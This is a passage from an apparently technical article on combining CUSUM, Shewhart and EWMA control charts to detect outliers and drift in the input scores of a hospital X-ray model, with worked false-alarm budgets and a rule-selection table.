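Limits at 3 sigma would cut the combined run length to about 206, so designers usually widen the limits when they add them to a CUSUM. Raising $h$ from 5 to about 5.24 brings the combined run length back to 465. Detection of a one-sigma shift then takes half a value longer, but the average delay for a lasting 5-sigma shift falls from 1.7 values to 1.07.

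The two rules overlap slightly when applied to the same values, because one high value can trigger both. *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes* (Abeygunawardana, 2007) measured this overlap by simulation. A CUSUM chart and a Shewhart chart that each had a run length of 1,000 had a combined run length of 510, slightly more than the 500 expected from independent charts. Adding a second CUSUM chart reduced this to 384, compared with 333 expected from three independent charts. Two CUSUM charts overlap more because they add up the same deviations.

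The average also doesn't show how unevenly false alarms arrive. A scheme that averages one a year has a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. In *New results for two-sided CUSUM-Shewhart control charts*, Knoth (2018) describes Yashchin's 1985 proposal to set the limits by the chance of having no false alarm in a chosen period. For a 10% chance of a false alarm within a year, a chart of daily means would need an average run length of about 3,460 days. Knoth also notes that exact run lengths are hard to calculate for a two-sided CUSUM with Shewhart limits, so simulation is often easier.

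Groundwater monitoring programmes have used the combined chart. A guide from the standards organisation ASTM (1998) defines it as a method sensitive to both immediate and gradual releases. The US laboratory PNNL analysed a two-year trial that began in January 2002 at a pond and a set of process trenches on the Hanford nuclear site. At the pond, the chart was better than a t-test at detecting a rise in concentration, with a false-positive rate of about 5% across the whole network. This supports using the combination in practice, but a comparison with a t-test cannot show how much the added limits contribute.

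### Several CUSUM charts, or one moving average

A CUSUM chart works best for the shift it is tuned to, so Abeygunawardana also tried running several at once. One design combines four CUSUM charts with a Shewhart limit at 3.32 sigma. The CUSUM charts use $k$ = 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, with thresholds of 11.97, 8.89, 5.88 and 3.07 respectively. Under normal conditions, each of the five charts has a run length of 1,115, and the combination has a run length of 370. Adding the Shewhart limit to a single CUSUM at a fixed false-alarm rate made large shifts easier to detect and small ones harder. Adding more CUSUM charts improved detection of the shifts those charts were tuned to. Nine CUSUM charts were hardly better than four, and two or three were often enough.

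The EWMA chart is a simpler alternative. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, Lucas and Saccucci (1990) found little practical difference between the run lengths of EWMA and CUSUM charts. At a run length of 465 under normal conditions, an EWMA chart took 33 values to detect a half-sigma shift and 10.1 to detect a one-sigma shift, compared with 38 and 10.4 for the CUSUM. The EWMA chart's weakness is inertia. If its average is near the lower limit when the mean rises by one sigma, detection takes about 13 values. Lucas and Saccucci recommend adding Shewhart limits at 4.0 to 4.5 sigma to an EWMA chart with a run length of 500.

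Giving more weight to the newest value makes the EWMA chart a compromise between the two rules. With a weight of 0.4, the chart in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* has the same false-alarm rate as the three-sigma rule. It detects a one-sigma shift after 12.7 values on average, compared with 44 for the three-sigma rule, and a three-sigma shift after 1.95, compared with 2.0.

This average is less suitable for detecting individual anomalies. An image 5 sigma out pushes it over its limit about 85% of the time, whereas the three-sigma rule flags such an image 98% of the time. The average also stays high after the anomalous image has passed, so the next image may trigger a signal even if it is ordinary. A hospital that has to decide which image to hold back still needs a limit on each score.

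### What an outlier does to a CUSUM

Suppose a CUSUM chart of single scores has $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, and its upper sum is at zero when a knee X-ray arrives that scores 5 sigma above the baseline. The sum rises to 4.5, which is too low to raise an alarm. Each ordinary value then lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so it takes about nine values to return to zero. About one time in three, random variation pushes the sum over 5 first, and the chart reports a drift although the stream has not changed.

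The cumulative sum is often already a little above zero when the outlier arrives. If we account for this, slightly more than half of such outliers lead to a false drift alarm.

More extreme images cause more false drift alarms. In the hospital where 0.5% of images are unsuitable and score 10 sigma out, each one adds 9.5 to the CUSUM, enough to raise an alarm by itself, so there is a false drift alarm every other day. The slower chart designed earlier for this hospital, with $k=0.25$ and $h=15.7$, can take one such image without raising an alarm, but two within 15 images of each other usually set it off. It was meant to give one false alarm a year but would give at least one a month.

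One remedy is to cap each value before adding it to the sum. With standardised values capped at 3, no image can add more than 2.5, and an outlier that arrives when the sum is at zero leads to a false alarm only about one time in twenty. Wu, Yu and Zhuang (2017), in *Properties and enhancements of robust likelihood CUSUM control chart*, study a chart that limits how much any one value can contribute to the log-likelihood ratio. They report that it detects small shifts well even when the data have long tails. Capping slightly delays the detection of very large shifts. If every score rises by 5 sigma, two capped values bring the sum exactly to 5, so the alarm needs a third.

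In 1982, Lucas and Crosier proposed a different remedy, which Lucas and Saccucci later applied to the EWMA chart. A single value beyond an outlier limit, often 4 sigma, does not enter the sum, but two in a row raise an alarm. A lone knee X-ray therefore has no effect on the chart, but a sudden large shift still raises an alarm almost at once.

This rule even gives some protection against a growing share of unsuitable images. If a share $p$ of images lies beyond the outlier limit and they arrive independently, the average wait for two in a row is

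$$\frac{1+p}{p^2}$$

images. At 100 images a day, that is about 400 days when $p$ is 0.5% and 6.5 days when it is 4%. Unfortunately, unsuitable images often do not arrive independently. A misfiled knee examination with two views is enough to raise a false alarm, so a hospital would have to count each examination only once.

Another option is to screen values with a general outlier test. *Cumulative sum chart modeled under the presence of outliers* adds Tukey's rule, which flags values far from the middle half of the data, to a two-sided CUSUM chart with an estimated baseline.

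Lucas and Saccucci recommend such robust methods only for processes in which outliers are known to occur, not for routine use. They point out that outliers are themselves a sign of quality problems that need fixing.

### Removing flagged images can remove the drift

Images flagged as outliers by the limit on each score can be removed before running the CUSUM if the drift affects every image. When all scores rise by 0.3 sigma, the mean of the unflagged scores rises by 0.29 sigma.

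Removing flagged images before calculating the daily mean fails if the drift consists of more unsuitable images. The earlier rise in their share from 0.5% to 4% moved the daily mean of all scores by 0.35 sigma of a single score. If the hospital removes the flagged images first, the daily mean does not move at all, because every unsuitable image is flagged and none are included in the CUSUM chart.

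Capping causes a milder form of the same problem. With a cap at 3 sigma, the same increase moves the mean of single scores by about 0.1 sigma instead of 0.35. Any method that protects the CUSUM from a few outliers also makes it less sensitive when there are many.

The hospital can solve this problem by holding a flagged image back from the model but keeping its score in the daily mean, where a single outlier has little effect. Alternatively, it can leave the scores of flagged images out of the mean and chart the number of flags separately, as described in the section on batches.

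If the hospital keeps the scores, a loose cap is still useful. A corrupted file could score 100 sigma above the baseline mean, where sigma is the standard deviation of a single score, and raise the mean of 100 images by 1 sigma. With a cap at 10 sigma, no image can move the daily mean by more than 0.1 sigma, and the evidence from the unsuitable images in the example stays intact. The hospital has to calculate its baseline with the same cap and include the usual 0.5% of unsuitable images.

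### A design for 100 images a day

Suppose the hospital uses Mahalanobis distance as its score, so only high scores matter. Suppose also that the sigma of its daily mean, estimated from past daily means, is about a tenth of the sigma of a single score. The hospital can then run three rules.

| Plotted value | Rule | False signals under normal conditions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each score | Limit 3 sigma of a single score above the baseline | One a week | Hold the image until someone has checked it |
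| Daily mean, scores capped at 10 sigma | Upper CUSUM with $k=0.5$ and $h=4.1$, in sigma of the daily mean | One a year | Investigate the source of the images |
| Daily mean, scores capped at 10 sigma | Limit 10 sigma of the daily mean above the baseline | Practically none from random variation | Stop the feed to the model |

The two rules are allowed different false-alarm rates because their alarms call for different responses. Checking a flagged image takes a minute, so one false flag a week is acceptable. Staff would check about four or five flagged images a week, and nearly 80% of the flags would be correct. If the scores are skewed, the 99.865th percentile of held-out scores can replace the 3-sigma limit at the same false-flag rate.

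Investigating a CUSUM alarm might take someone a day or two, so the CUSUM has a much smaller false-alarm budget. Stopping the feed leaves radiologists without the model, so it should happen only when the model's output is probably worthless.

Statistical significance is therefore the wrong basis for the third limit. If daily means were normally distributed, random variation would trigger a limit at 4 sigma of the daily mean only about once in 86 years. But the replacement scanner raises every score by half a sigma of a single score, which moves the daily mean by 5 sigma. The 4-sigma limit would have an 84% chance of stopping the feed on the first day, even though the change may be harmless. A limit at 10 sigma of the daily mean corresponds to an average rise of one sigma of a single score, or about ten more unsuitable images a day than usual.

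The next table shows how the three rules would respond to different changes. Before each change, the hospital gets about 0.6 flags a day, including the correct ones.

| Change | Flags | CUSUM of daily means | Wide limit on the daily mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One knee image, 5 sigma out | Flagged with probability 0.98 | No effect on average | Not reached |
| New scanner, every score up 0.5 sigma | 1.1 a day | Alarm on the first or second day | Not reached |
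| Unsuitable images up from 0.5% to 4%, 10 sigma out | 4.1 a day | Alarm after about two days | Not reached |
| Daily mean rises by 0.01 of its own sigma a day | No visible change | Alarm within about two months | Not reached |
| Software fault, every score up 2 sigma | 16 a day | Alarm on the first day | Crossed on the first day |

The single knee image has no effect on the CUSUM because it raises the daily mean by half of that mean's standard deviation, which the allowance cancels.

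If a fault begins in the morning, waiting for the daily mean delays detection by most of a day. The hospital can instead apply the wide limit to the mean of the latest 100 images, updated after each new image. A fault that raises every score by 5 sigma would then push the mean past the limit after about 20 images. Overlapping means normally require recalculated limits, but this limit is so far out that the overlap hardly matters.

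After an alarm, staff look for a cause around the date the change began, as estimated from the CUSUM, and have experts label recent images. If they find and repair a fault, they should restart the CUSUM at half its threshold in case the repair did not work. For a chart with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 values to 6.35, while the average number of values before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. If the change is harmless, staff can compare a new baseline with the original and then approve it.

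All these budgets assume independent values, so the hospital should first try the three rules on several months of past scores. If the CUSUM raises five alarms in a quiet half-year, its threshold is too low or its sigma is wrong.

### Reading flags and alarms together

Westgard and colleagues noticed that which rule signals can help a laboratory tell systematic errors from random ones. The error is more likely to be systematic, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument, if only the CUSUM passes its threshold, and more likely to be random if only a single measurement crosses the Shewhart limit. When both rules signal, they suggest looking at the CUSUM line, since a smooth climb points to a systematic error and abrupt jumps point to a large random one.

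The same reasoning works for an input stream, except that a flag on the day of a CUSUM alarm means little, because the hospital gets at least one flag on almost half of all days even when nothing has changed. Staff should instead count the flags since the CUSUM was last at zero and compare their daily average with the usual 0.6.

A flag without an alarm usually means an individual anomaly. Someone checks the image but has no reason to suspect the rest of the stream. If the flagged image is a proper chest X-ray, it is probably one of the budgeted false flags.

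A CUSUM alarm with no more three-sigma flags than usual points to a small change in many images, so examining individual images will rarely help. Comparing the average score by scanner, clinic and software version is better.

If a CUSUM alarm coincides with an unusual number of three-sigma flags, the flagged images are the best clue to the cause. Images of knees and skulls suggest that a clinic is mislabelling its files. If most are proper chest X-rays, the whole stream has probably shifted so far that ordinary images now cross the limit, and the flags are no longer useful for finding anomalies. Staff should also check whether the flagged images all belong to one examination. Four images from one patient, each 10 sigma above the mean, raise the daily mean by 4 of its own standard deviations, which can trigger the CUSUM or nearly do so even though the stream has not changed.

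When there is neither a flag nor an alarm, the scores look as they did during the baseline period. This is not enough to show that the model still works, for the reasons given at the start. It also doesn't rule out a drift that has just begun, because in the slow ramp above, the CUSUM typically stays below its threshold for several weeks.

### Choosing a rule

The hospital's design suits a moderate volume of images and a model whose errors a radiologist can still catch. A clinic with five images a day can't rely on daily means to dilute an outlier, because one image 10 sigma out raises that day's mean by 4.5 times the mean's own standard deviation. An online service with a million inputs a day can calculate a precise mean every few minutes, but it has to widen the limit on single scores to keep false flags manageable.

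| Change to detect | Size | Batch size | Cost of delay | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One odd input | 5 sigma of a single score or more | None | High, if someone acts on each output | Limit on each score, at 3 sigma or a percentile, and wider at high volume |
| One odd input | Below 3 sigma of a single score | None | Any | Neither rule is reliable, so find a better score |
| Lasting shift in all inputs | Up to about 2 sigma of the batch mean | About 100 | Moderate, a few days | CUSUM of batch means |
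| Lasting shift in all inputs | 0.5 to 1 sigma of a single score | None | High, hours matter | CUSUM of capped single scores |
| Lasting shift in all inputs | Above 3 sigma of the batch mean | About 100 or more | Moderate | Three-sigma rule on batch means, which is simpler and about as fast |
| Slow ramp | Small at first | About 100 or more | Low, weeks | CUSUM of batch means with a fixed baseline |
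| Growing share of odd inputs | A few percentage points | About 100 | Moderate | CUSUM of batch means that include flagged inputs, or of flag counts if false flags are rare |
| Sudden failure of the source | Above 1 sigma in every score | Latest 100 inputs | Very high | Wide limit on the mean |
| Any lasting change at low volume | Any | Fewer than about 10 a day | Moderate | CUSUM of capped single scores, or of weekly means |

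All these choices assume that changes are accidental. Neither rule is designed to detect a sender who knows the limits and can keep every input inside them.
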